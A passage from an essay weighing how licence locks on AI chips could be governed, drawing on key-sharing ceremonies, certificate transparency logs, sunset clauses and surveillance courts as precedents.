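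Dividing a key among several holders has a better record. Since 2010 ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, has protected the main key of the domain name system this way. The key is held at two sites, each with seven volunteers from around the world. At least three of a site's seven must attend before anyone can use the key there, and ICANN broadcasts the proceedings. No one is known to have misused the key.

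An AI lock is harder to design because key-holders also have power when they refuse to sign. If a chip needs signatures from *k* of *n* key-holders, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop it by withholding theirs. Buterin's scheme requires all three signatures, so any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI chips. If the chips instead needed five signatures from nine holders, it would take five refusals to stop them. The holders also need to be independent of each other, unlike the two agencies that were to share the Clipper chip's keys, which both answered to the same president.

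Public rules work best when outsiders can check each decision. In 2011 an intruder forged website certificates, and someone used them to spy on about 300,000 Iranians. After that, browser makers began to require public logs of new certificates. In 2015 Google used these logs to discover that the security firm Symantec had issued certificates for Google's websites without permission, and browsers eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. A similar log of chip licences could show that officials had refused a licence for a newspaper's data centre while approving identical ones. The log would help only if someone could then punish the officials, as the browser makers punished Symantec.

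Expiry dates have a poor record of ending surveillance powers. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 new powers to expire at the end of 2005. It then made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the other two until 2020. The government used one of those two to secretly collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A chip could apply an expiry date more strictly by unlocking permanently on a fixed day unless most members of a treaty signed an extension. But this would work only if the device enforced the date. Windows accepted some software signed with Nvidia's stolen certificates even though the certificates had expired.

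Courts have a mixed record as a check on surveillance, and secrecy weakens them. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents hears mostly from the government. It rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012, although its judges often demanded changes first. The AI Futures Project suggests courts as a backstop against bad regulation. That could work in the United States, but China's courts answer to the Communist Party.

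Courts would also need time to hear appeals. If licences last a week, a company's chips would stop long before a court heard its case, so the law would have to let them keep running until then, unless there was an immediate danger. Courts could handle such cases for a few hundred data centres. But if every phone and laptop had a lock, hundreds of thousands of owners a week could be wrongly refused a renewal, and most would never get a hearing.
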